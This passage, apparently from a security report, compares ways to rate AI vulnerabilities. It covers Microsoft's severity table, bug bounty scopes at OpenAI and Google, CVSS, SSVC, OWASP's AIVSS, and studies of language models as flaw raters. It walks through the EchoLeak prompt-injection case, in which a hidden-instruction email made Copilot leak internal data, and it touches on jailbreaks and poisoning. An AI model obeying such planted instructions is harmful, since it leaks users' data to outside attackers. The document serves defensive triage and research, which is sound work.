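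A leak's severity rating can depend more on how the data got out than on what it contained. Suppose a user pasted an email into the assistant, and the model later repeated it to a stranger who sent a cleverly worded prompt. The triager could treat this as input extraction, which is rated Important at most, and Low if the email was only General data. But the stranger also used a prompt to obtain another user's data without any click, which seems to fit the Critical row. The table has no rule for choosing between these ratings.

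Membership inference takes more work. Microsoft counts it only if an attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence, but it sets no figure. Suppose the researcher's test flags 90% of the people whose records were in the training data and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If half the people tested were patients at the clinic, 90% of the flags are correct. If only one in a hundred was a patient, the share of correct flags is

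0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

The same test could therefore pass or fail depending on whom the attacker wants to check. A husband with good reason to suspect that his wife attends the clinic would learn a lot from a positive result, while an insurer screening a whole city would get mostly false alarms.

If the triager accepts the report, they would rate it Moderate, because patient records are surely confidential. Being in this training set reveals that someone is a patient at an HIV clinic, which may be the most sensitive fact in the record. Being in a training set that covered every adult in the country would reveal almost nothing, but the rating would still be Moderate if the data were confidential. Inferring a patient's income from the HIV clinic's model would get a higher rating, Important, though it is arguably a smaller intrusion.

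For the jailbreak, the triager has to check whether the explanation goes beyond what is readily available to the public. If it does, the report is in scope, but it has no severity level that the triager could use to compare it with the other two reports, or even with other harmful content. Microsoft's list of categories also includes inappropriate language, so a swearing assistant and a recipe for poison gas could both be in scope, and the table would not rank one above the other. Any sensible team would investigate the poison gas first, but it would be using its own judgement.

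Triagers have some freedom to correct odd results. Microsoft describes its ratings as guidelines, considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, and reserves the right to classify anything the table doesn't cover. But triagers don't have to find out what the affected customer would lose, whereas Van hamme and colleagues start with that question.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that they named the flaw EchoLeak and contacted the Microsoft Security Response Center.

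The Copilot flaw described in Aim Security's *EchoLeak* closely resembles the leaked mail in the invented example. An outside attacker sends an employee an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions, and Copilot follows them and passes internal data to the attacker. According to *EchoLeak*, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history and files Copilot had fetched.

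The researchers reported several versions of the EchoLeak flaw. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains that the first needed the victim to click a link, and that the team then developed one that needed no click. Under Microsoft's current table, removing the click raised the flaw from Important to Critical, though the stolen data was the same.

Microsoft classified the EchoLeak flaw as Critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws. The copy of the entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) shows that Microsoft published it on 11 June 2025 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and recorded that an attack needs no user interaction.

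That last point involved a judgement. Goldman writes that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background. In Ravia's more technical account, Copilot looks up relevant material in response to a question, so the malicious email has no effect until the victim asks about a related topic. Microsoft evidently doesn't count ordinary use of the product as interaction. This seems right, since people buy an assistant to ask it questions, but a triager who took "no user interaction" literally could have rated the flaw Important.

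EchoLeak also combined several weaknesses, and Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in the main version, some specific to AI and others familiar from ordinary web security. Under Microsoft's severity table for Windows, a flaw that becomes more serious in combination with behaviour Microsoft intended gets the more serious rating. The AI table has no such rule, but one is hardly necessary for prompt injection, because the triager rates the final effect regardless of how many steps led to it.

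Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. In its advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, Microsoft said that it had fully mitigated the problem, that users had nothing to do and that it published the entry for transparency. Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to Heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation when it assessed the entry three days later. Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products and was adding more layers of defence, but neither this statement nor the advisory describes the technical change.

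Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found more problems in May. He called five months very long for a flaw like this, and said Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and teach them about a new type of vulnerability. A Critical rating gives a flaw priority, but engineers still have to work out how to fix it.

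The discoverers give conflicting accounts of whether a customer could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting would have stopped it. Aim Security's shorter page says that organisations could use labels that restrict sensitive data, or configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If the shorter page is right, some businesses were much safer than others. A threat model of each business would have revealed this, whereas Microsoft's single rating applied to all of them.

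The rating of such a flaw has limited practical use for customers. Companies normally use severity levels to decide which updates to install first, but EchoLeak left them nothing to install. A later Copilot flaw also required no customer action, according to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Customers can still learn from the researchers' account of EchoLeak that attackers can reach the assistant through outside email, and add that to their own threat models.

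### What OpenAI and Google accept

Many companies pay outside researchers for reports of flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. Each bounty has scope rules that determine which reports the company will consider for payment.

OpenAI runs one programme for conventional security flaws and, since March 2026, another for safety and abuse. In the safety programme, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of prompt injection by a third party if the attack works at least half the time, hijacks a victim's agent, and leads to a harmful action or a leak of sensitive information. It also accepts reports that an agent performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or that a model reveals proprietary information related to its reasoning. Researchers who report other harmful actions by an agent must show plausible and material harm.

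The 50% rule keeps triagers from spending time on behaviour they can't reproduce, which is a problem with models that answer differently each time. But an attacker can send ten malicious emails, and if each has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This attack would fail OpenAI's test because each email works less than 50% of the time. Microsoft's table sets no minimum success rate for prompt injection, though a low rate might affect how Microsoft judges ease of exploitation.

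Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues but covers attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data or steal a model's parameters. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, however, lists prompt injections among the flaws covered. The two reports can both be true if Google rejects an injection that only produces strange text but pays for one that steals data. Microsoft makes a similar distinction by leaving the severity blank for altered output.

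Google's rewards also depend on the product. Reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 for a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini app, and up to $15,000 for a standard one such as AI Studio. The product tier roughly reflects how many people are at risk, which Microsoft's severity table leaves out.

| Report | Microsoft | OpenAI's safety programme | Google |
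|---|---|---|---|
| An email makes the assistant leak a user's data | Critical or Important | In scope if it works at least half the time | In scope |
| A jailbreak produces rude language | A listed content category, no severity | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| A jailbreak gives weapons information that is hard to find | In scope, no severity | Out of scope, except in private campaigns on certain harms | Out of scope |

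The companies disagree most about jailbreaks. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives several reasons for excluding them. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact on users is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks.

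These are good reasons not to pay for each jailbreak, but a jailbreak can still harm people outside the session, for example if a chatbot helps someone make a weapon. Google still wants to hear about harmful content, and Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, direct people to the feedback button in each product. Reports sent that way include the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. OpenAI instead invites selected researchers to private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

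For flaws outside its listed categories, OpenAI considers a reward only if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has specific steps that would fix it. This condition helps explain the exclusions, since a bounty suits problems that an engineer can fix, and many jailbreaks can't be fixed with specific steps. An out-of-scope report may therefore describe a serious harm that the company handles elsewhere, so a team that borrows these rules shouldn't treat "out of scope" as the lowest severity.

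### What a table does well

A severity table saves time when there are many reports. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in a year, up from $17 million to 344 the year before. A single Microsoft research challenge brought in nearly 700 reports. Drawing an attack tree for each one would be impractical, but a triager who knows the facts can look up a rating in a minute.

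Establishing the facts about a reported flaw takes longer than looking up its severity in the table. Paverd explains that Microsoft's team first reproduces the flaw, often after asking the researcher for more information. The team then assesses the severity with the product's engineers, who start on a fix at the same time. The table only speeds up the assessment of severity. In *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, Garland (2026) writes that poorly researched, AI-generated reports are flooding technology companies and making real flaws harder to find. The table is little help with these reports, because a triager has to identify the false ones before applying it.

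Companies also try to get better evidence from researchers. Microsoft asks for a proof of concept, such as a video or written steps that reproduce the flaw. OpenAI now pays extra for high-quality reports in its security programme, with a maximum payout of $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

Consistency matters more when a rating determines how much a researcher earns. Two triagers who agree that an attack steals another user's data without requiring a click will both rate it Critical, regardless of the product or how the researcher presents the attack. With MATRA, they would also have to agree on the attacker's skill, the strength of every control and the owner's losses. The table produces less consistent ratings where its terms are vague, such as "sufficient" confidence in membership inference.

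The third benefit is a common framework that outside researchers and Microsoft's engineers can use to discuss a flaw's impact, which is partly why Microsoft introduced the AI ratings. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) explains that AI flaws are harder to classify and report because they often exploit systems that behave probabilistically and fall outside traditional threat models. This makes a common framework especially useful for AI. With a published table, a researcher who makes Copilot say something odd can see that Microsoft probably won't act on the report unless the same trick also exposes someone's data.

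Researchers will focus on the kinds of flaws that the table rates highly. For Microsoft, that means more people looking for flaws like EchoLeak and fewer studying attacks that only make a model give wrong answers. This suits an office assistant fairly well, but a company whose model reads X-rays should write different rows before inviting reports.

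## Do numerical scores rank AI flaws reliably?

A severity score uses general factors, such as how much access the attacker needs, so it should let a team compare any two flaws, including kinds that a severity table doesn't list. The evidence so far suggests that such scores rank AI flaws only roughly. Very different attacks often get the same score, and raters often disagree about the factors.

### CVSS

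CVSS gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. The score describes the flaw itself and doesn't depend on who runs the software. Version 3.1 calculates it from eight factors.

| Factor | What the rater decides | Possible ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network, adjacent, local, physical |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low, high |
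| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, low, high |
| User interaction | Whether someone else has to act, for example by clicking a link | None, required |
| Scope | Whether the attack reaches beyond the authority of the flawed component | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three factors) | How much harm of each kind the attack does | None, low, high |

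Scope is the least intuitive factor. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains that scope records whether an attack crosses from one security authority to another, regardless of how bad the damage is.

Each rating has a fixed weight. If the scope is unchanged, the calculation is:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

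score = exploitability + impact, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies this formula to a hospital assistant built on a language model. In one attack, someone injects a prompt to change the assistant's medical advice. The attack works over the network, has low complexity, and needs neither privileges nor a victim's help, so its exploitability is 3.89. Harm to integrity is rated High, which has a weight of 0.56, and there is no other harm, so the impact is 3.60 and the overall score is 7.5.

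Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 are Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are High, and 9.0 or above are Critical. The hospital attack is therefore High. If a clinician had to click something first, its exploitability would fall to 2.84 and its score to 6.5, which is Medium. Microsoft's severity table similarly gives a lower rating to attacks that require a click.

CVSS has optional factors for circumstances that change over time and for the user's own environment. But *Prompting the Priorities* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) points out that it doesn't recommend any action. Teams often treat every flaw that scores above a cut-off, such as 7.0, as urgent. This works badly when more flaws pass the cut-off than the team can fix.

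### SSVC

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University and CISA developed, ends in an action instead of a number. The analyst answers four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- How much technical damage would it do?
- How much would it harm the organisation's mission or people's wellbeing?

A decision tree then leads from the answers to one of four outcomes. "Track" means the team monitors the flaw but does nothing yet, and "Track*" means it monitors the flaw more closely. "Attend" means it takes some action, such as reviewing its exposure, and "Act" means it fixes the flaw immediately. The tree involves no arithmetic, so the team doesn't have to assign points to harms such as a power cut.

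The last question makes the result specific to the organisation. Al Haddad and colleagues give the example of a flaw that attackers are already exploiting and does a lot of technical damage. It would probably lead to "Act" in a power plant, but a leisure centre running the same software might get a less urgent outcome because far less depends on it. CISA publishes its own answers to the first three questions for tens of thousands of known flaws, but leaves the last question to each organisation.

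This makes SSVC slower than a single published score, especially for an organisation with thousands of flaws. The question about exploitation is also less useful for a flaw in a company's own agent. CISA tracks flaws in products that many organisations use, so the booking business in the MATRA example would have to look for signs of an attack in its own logs.

### AIVSS

OWASP is developing the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a score specifically for agents. Version 0.8 appears to be the latest, and Huang (2026) dates it to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

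AIVSS is based on the assumption that the same flaw does more damage in an agent than in ordinary software. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that exposes a database. This is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but could be catastrophic in an agent, because the agent might read the database, work out what is valuable and email it to a competitor.

The assessor starts with a base score from CVSS 4.0, which rates harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems connected to it. The assessor then scores ten characteristics of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full):

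- acting without human approval;
- the reach of its tools;
- control through natural language;
- use of information about its surroundings;
- unpredictable behaviour;
- decisions that nobody can trace;
- memory that lasts between sessions;
- changing identities or permissions;
- working with other agents;
- changing its own code, instructions or tools.

The formula adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

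uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection. By default, the assessor uses 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1.00 for the mitigation factor.

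In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the direct harm is small. The agent scores 0.5 for autonomy and 1 each for language, context, unpredictability, opacity, memory and self-modification, for a total of 6.5. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding it to 2.1 gives 7.08, which rounds to an AIVSS score of 7.1. This changes the flaw's rating from Low to High.

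When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent rather than focusing on the technical flaw. For example, removing the assistant's long-term memory and its ability to modify itself would reduce the factor sum to 4.5 and the score to 5.5. This is an advantage over CVSS, whose base score wouldn't show the developer which of the agent's powers to remove.

As a ranking, however, the score is less useful. The table below lists all ten of OWASP's examples in order of their CVSS scores.

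| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes over the agent that directs the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Compromised software library takes over the host | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| Agent keeps an administrator's credentials | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Attacker impersonates someone with a deepfake | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
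| One message causes errors in a chain of agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| False data makes an agent shut down a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| Employee poisons an agent's reference database | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| Agents fail to log their actions properly | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| Attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

CVSS puts three of these examples in the Critical band, three in High, three in Medium and one in Low. AIVSS puts seven in Critical and three in High. Ties aside, only the deepfake and the chain of errors change places between the two rankings, although OWASP warns that the uplift can significantly reshuffle the order of findings.

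AIVSS often can't change the CVSS order of flaws in a single agent. If an assessor scores the agent's ten characteristics once and uses the default multipliers, with a factor sum of 6.5, each extra CVSS point adds about 0.37 points to the AIVSS score. The scores are closer together, but the flaws stay in the same order. The order can change only if the assessor scores the characteristics separately for each flaw, as OWASP does in its examples, or gives the flaws different ratings for exploits or protections.

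The mitigation factor can matter more than everything else in the formula. Strong protection multiplies the score by 0.67, which reduces even the maximum of 10 to 6.7, so an assessor who accepts that the protections are strong can't rate any flaw above Medium. OWASP calls 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their protections work. Until then, a team should be careful about lowering a score this way.

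### Arithmetic with ordinal ratings

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, meaning that they show which flaws are worse but not by how much. The difference in harm between scores of 5.0 and 6.0 may not be the same as between 9.0 and 10.0. OWASP therefore tells assessors not to average scores, and to treat scores within the same band as equal.

This advice is sensible, but it gives a team no way to choose among the seven Critical examples. Oddly, it also means a team should ignore the difference between 9.0 and 10.0, although OWASP regards the smaller difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because it crosses from Medium to High.

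The warning applies to the final score, but the formula's first step also involves arithmetic on ordinal ratings. For instance, it counts going from no memory to partial memory as adding exactly as much risk as going from partial to full autonomy.

Suppose two agents have the same flaw, with a CVSS score of 5.0. The first agent has six of the ten characteristics partially, and the second has two of them fully. Their factor sums are 3.0 and 2.0, so with the default multipliers they score 6.5 and 6.0. If OWASP had set "partial" to 0.3 instead of 0.5, it would still fall between absent and full, but the first agent would score 5.9 and rank below the second. The ranking therefore depends on a number that the designers could reasonably have set differently.

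MATRA's risk matrix has the same weakness, but it has only a few possible results, so it is less likely to seem more precise than it is. OWASP is also working on an SSVC decision tree for agents, which it intends teams to use with AIVSS.

### Different attacks, similar scores

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether existing scoring systems could distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, model extraction and poisoning. They scored every attack under CVSS, SSVC and two older systems, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity) rated each factor, and the researchers averaged the ratings and reviewed the models' reasoning.

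Most factors hardly varied between attacks. The CVSS attack vector was "Network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, so it was little help in ranking them. DREAD rates damage out of ten, and nearly every attack got a 7, 8 or 9. Mansour Bahar and Wazan found only one CVSS factor, attack complexity, suitable for telling the attacks apart.

The consequences are clearest for model extraction and membership inference, where the 16 attacks received only two different CVSS scores, 6.8 and 8.6. Copying a company's model and finding out whether someone's record was in the training data are very different harms, but CVSS counts both as a High loss of confidentiality. SSVC did no better, giving its most urgent outcome to 21 of the 24 attacks that involved extraction, inference or poisoning.

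The CVSS scores for the poisoning attacks did vary, however, from 5.3 (Medium) to 9.3 (Critical). One attack needed local access and some privileges, while another worked over the network without privileges. CVSS can separate attacks that differ in the factors it measures.

Low variation also doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, since some of the attacks may be about equally dangerous. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had no independent measure of harm to compare with the scores. Averaging three raters' scores tends to remove extreme values, which would make the attacks look more alike.

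Mansour Bahar and Wazan compared the models' ratings with published ones for nine ordinary flaws and found them closely aligned, but this check is weaker than it first appears. For CVSS, the ratings matched completely in seven cases, though the models may have seen the published ratings in training. For SSVC, at least one answer differed in eight cases. Mansour Bahar and Wazan mainly attribute the differences to changes since the original assessments. Such changes could explain different answers about whether a flaw is still under attack, but not about its technical impact. The SSVC results therefore deserve less confidence than those for CVSS.

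Nagaraja and Bahsi used a different method but reached similar scores, and they explain why. They analysed three goals an attacker might have in the hospital: interfering with treatment, leaking patients' records and making the system unavailable. Many of the attacks, including prompt injection, taking over a user's session and extracting the model, scored about 7.5.

Most of these attacks work over the network, have low complexity, and need no privileges or user interaction. Nagaraja and Bahsi also give each goal just one kind of harm and rate it High. With these ratings and an unchanged scope, the formula always gives 7.5. CVSS 3.1 also lacks factors for some AI behaviour, such as an agent that calls its tools in an endless loop or a prompt that runs up a huge bill. The analyst has to approximate these with the existing factors, which makes different attacks look even more alike.

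### CVSS inside an attack tree

Nagaraja and Bahsi get more information from the same scores by placing them in attack trees. They score each step of an attack only on exploitability, using the score of a similar published flaw. Hijacking a clinician's computer gets 3.89, for example, and using a stolen access key gets 2.07. They combine these scores by the same rule as MATRA, taking the highest where the attacker can choose between steps and the lowest where every step is necessary.

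They add the impact only at the top of the tree, which avoids counting the same harm twice and lets them use the same step in several trees. For example, a stolen session could help an attacker either change a treatment or leak a record.

The hospital can then compare defences even when the original scores are tied. The prompt injection starts with an exploitability of 3.89. Guardrails on the prompts alone reduce this to 2.22, and hardening all five ways into the prompt channel reduces it to 1.62. By the CVSS formula, the overall score falls from 7.5 to 5.9 with the guardrails, or to 5.3 with the hardening. Once all five are hardened, requiring human approval doesn't lower the score further, although Nagaraja and Bahsi still see it as a useful last safeguard.

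One of Nagaraja and Bahsi's rules can make a system look safer than it is. The rule treats the injection step as difficult if most of the ways to reach it are difficult, or if there is a tie. Suppose an attacker has two easy ways in, and the hospital makes one of them difficult. In their example, the tie lowers the injection step's exploitability score from 2.84 to 1.62, even though the attacker can still use the other way in. They call this rule conservative, but a cautious defender would count a tie as easy.

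Borrowed scores also limit what the trees can show. Nagaraja and Bahsi estimate likelihood from CVSS exploitability scores, which describe how easy a flaw is to use. The scores don't measure whether anyone wants to attack this particular hospital, which MATRA's list of threat sources is meant to capture.

### How far raters disagree

A formula always gives the same score for the same ratings, so most of the unreliability comes from the people or models choosing the ratings. Feng and colleagues tested eight language models on 240 reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI and machine learning software. For each report, the software's maintainers and the researcher who submitted it had already agreed on CVSS ratings. Many of the flaws were conventional, including 69 cases of cross-site scripting, a common web flaw that lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser. The study is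 therefore better evidence about raters than about flaws peculiar to AI.

Without further training, the best model chose the right severity level for 49.6% of the reports. Always answering "Medium" would have been right for 39.2%. A small model fine-tuned on other reports reached 56.3%, but Feng and colleagues chose the best training set-up using the same 240 reports, so that figure is probably too high.

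The size and direction of the errors matter more for triage than the accuracy. Even the best combination of model and prompt was wrong by 1.58 points on average. Every combination overestimated the severity of at least 45% of the reports, and the worst did so for 91%. Between 5% and 42% of the answers were wrong by two levels or more, such as High for a Low flaw. When the prompt included an example, no model rated more than one of the 25 Low reports as Low.

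Random errors by a rater move some flaws up the queue and others down, but a rater that overestimates the severity of most minor flaws ranks them among the serious ones.

Feng and colleagues examined four reports to find the causes. The models often treated possible harm as if it had already happened. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files and said this could lead to further attacks. The agreed rating for confidentiality was None because the flaw disclosed no data, but every model that gave a usable answer chose High. Models also confused serious damage with a change of scope, and they assumed the worst when a report left something out. A low score is especially hard to justify from a report because the rater must conclude that no worse attack is possible.

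The eight models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are far weaker than current ones, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. Feng and colleagues also tried a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports and gave it software for the calculations. It made no arithmetic errors, but it still exaggerated one flaw, which let a user change an account's email address without entering a password. The model inferred that an attacker could then take over the account, which the report did not claim, and scored the flaw 6.1. When the researchers supplied a structured summary that separated observed effects from claimed ones, the score fell to 4.2. Four reports are too few to estimate how often a current model makes this mistake.

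Published scores from human experts also disagree. The US National Vulnerability Database scored the same four flaws and differed from Huntr on three of them. It gave the email flaw 3.5 (Low), while Huntr gave it 8.1 (High). The other two pairs were closer, at 8.8 against 9.3 and 9.8 against 9.4. This is a tiny sample, but a model can't match both sources when they disagree. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible judgements.

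Replacing the number with a decision tree doesn't remove this problem. Al Haddad and colleagues asked four inexpensive models to answer the SSVC questions for 384 ordinary flaws, using twelve styles of prompt. The models' final decisions barely agreed with those based on CISA's answers, scoring between 0.06 and 0.10 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models also tended to recommend more urgent action than necessary. They are older than most current alternatives, so their scores are weak evidence about today's best raters. But the Huntr results also erred upwards, which makes sense in both cases if a rater assumes the worst about missing facts.

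Teams can reduce some of these errors without a better model. Feng and colleagues recommend that the model choose only the ratings and that ordinary software calculate the score. They also recommend that the model list any facts missing from a report, and refer High or Critical cases to a person if they depend on missing information or a chain of possible consequences.

### Should likelihood affect priority?

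The usual way to rank risks is to multiply impact by likelihood, as MATRA does. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* argued that this doesn't work for systems at massive scale. Microsoft recommends using impact to set the priority and likelihood to shape the response. For example, a rare but severe failure might need human review, while a frequent one needs automatic controls.

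The argument depends on how many people use the system. Suppose a failure occurs once in a million uses. With a billion uses a day, it happens about

1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 times a day

A team that rates this failure "unlikely" will badly underestimate it. Attackers can also create scale by trying again, as with the ten malicious emails that would fail OpenAI's test. If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

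1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The mistake in these examples is to rate the likelihood of failure for a single use when the harm comes from all uses combined. Multiplication itself isn't the problem, since the first example also relies on it. A team can avoid the mistake by estimating how often the failure will occur in a year across the whole system. For a small shop whose assistant handles 500 messages a day, the same one-in-a-million failure would occur about once every five and a half years, so the shop can reasonably give it a lower priority than Microsoft would.

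Microsoft's argument is stronger when the harm is catastrophic. Likelihood estimates for rare events are very uncertain, and multiplying a huge harm by a tiny, uncertain probability can drop it from the list. Microsoft says this creates false comfort and pressures teams to dismiss severe risks. Some harms are bad enough that a team should investigate them even if it thinks they are unlikely.

But if likelihood has no effect on priority, too much work becomes urgent. In the booking business, for example, eight of the nine scenarios would tie for first place. Ordinary software has the same problem. Al Haddad and colleagues report that attackers exploit only 2–7% of vulnerabilities. If this also holds for the severe ones, a team with 200 severe flaws can expect attackers to exploit 4 to 14 of them. Without an estimate of likelihood, the team has no good way to choose which to fix first.

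That percentage may be too low for AI. Many attacks on agents are just text, so anyone who reads about one can copy it. OWASP gives this as a reason for setting its threat multiplier at 0.97 for attacks that have only been demonstrated, almost the same as for attacks criminals are using. For an agent that reads email from strangers, OWASP's multiplier is probably more accurate than a figure from ordinary software.

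Incident records don't settle how to rank the risks either. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that OWASP based a quarter of the weight in its latest list of risks on 6,639 real incidents and the rest on a vote by practitioners. Prompt injection stayed first even though the records contain few cases of it. OWASP says this is because organisations work hard to block prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks appear in public databases. This is plausible, but there could be just as few records if people had exaggerated the risk. A team could learn more by attacking its own system repeatedly and counting the successes.

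The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a draft of a new system for scoring jailbreaks by severity and likelihood. The draft focuses on jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, each jailbreak gets four ratings, each from 0 to 3. Two measure severity by how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do and how many kinds of attack it helps with. The other two measure likelihood by how easy the jailbreak is to discover and to use.

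The draft adds the ratings instead of multiplying them, so a severe jailbreak keeps part of its score even if it is very hard to find. The extra capability a jailbreak provides also limits how high or low its score can go, so one that offers nothing beyond existing tools can't become urgent just because it is easy. This meets part of Microsoft's objection while still using likelihood to separate jailbreaks of similar severity. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

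## How much do threat models find, and what do they cost?

Threat modelling is meant to uncover flaws that nobody has reported yet, but researchers know little about how many it finds. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) point out in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* that few studies analyse its use in practice, although it is considered a best practice. The studies covered here are small, and several concern ordinary software. They suggest that beginners need about an hour of work to identify each correct threat and still miss roughly two thirds of the threats in a standard catalogue. Methods designed for AI cover the best-known attacks but have large gaps.

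### Three AI methods on one firm's system

Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three threat modelling methods for AI on a real system at a small firm. They chose the methods from a literature search that began with 337 papers and ended with eight.

- The AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework sorts a system's assets into groups, such as data and models, and lists STRIDE threats for each group.
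- ADMIn starts from three targets of attack, which are datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is the software from *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*. It reads the assets from a diagram and looks up matching threats in published catalogues.

The firm's system reads customers' emails and attached PDFs, then writes market reports for them. Its diagram has 10 processes (3 of which use language models), 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The firm gets its language models from Microsoft's cloud and doesn't develop its own. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues limited the comparison to four processes they count as AI-aided, and to the data entering and leaving them.

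They then matched each method's threats to the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main risks in software built on language models.

| OWASP category | What goes wrong | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Someone's text overrides the model's instructions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The model's output reveals private data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
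| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A model or library from outside is unsafe | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the output without checking it | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | The system has more power than it needs | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | The model reveals the developer's instructions | No | No | No |
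| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Someone exploits the index that supplies the model with documents | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | People rely on false output | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests use up computing capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the nine categories that apply, the AIaaS framework covers three and the other two methods cover four each. Five categories are missed by all three methods. The supply chain gap is a problem for a firm that depends on somebody else's model. For an agent with more tools, excessive agency would probably be the more serious gap, since much of the harm in the booking business comes from actions that the developer allowed.

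Surprisingly, the AIaaS framework would miss prompt injection in software that reads strangers' emails, even though it is meant for AI systems. It does include evasion, where an attacker manipulates outside input to change the model's behaviour or bypass the intended processing. Evasion is close to prompt injection, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues matched a threat to a category only when the fit was clear. A developer using the framework might therefore look in the right place and still overlook the malicious email, as could happen with plain STRIDE.

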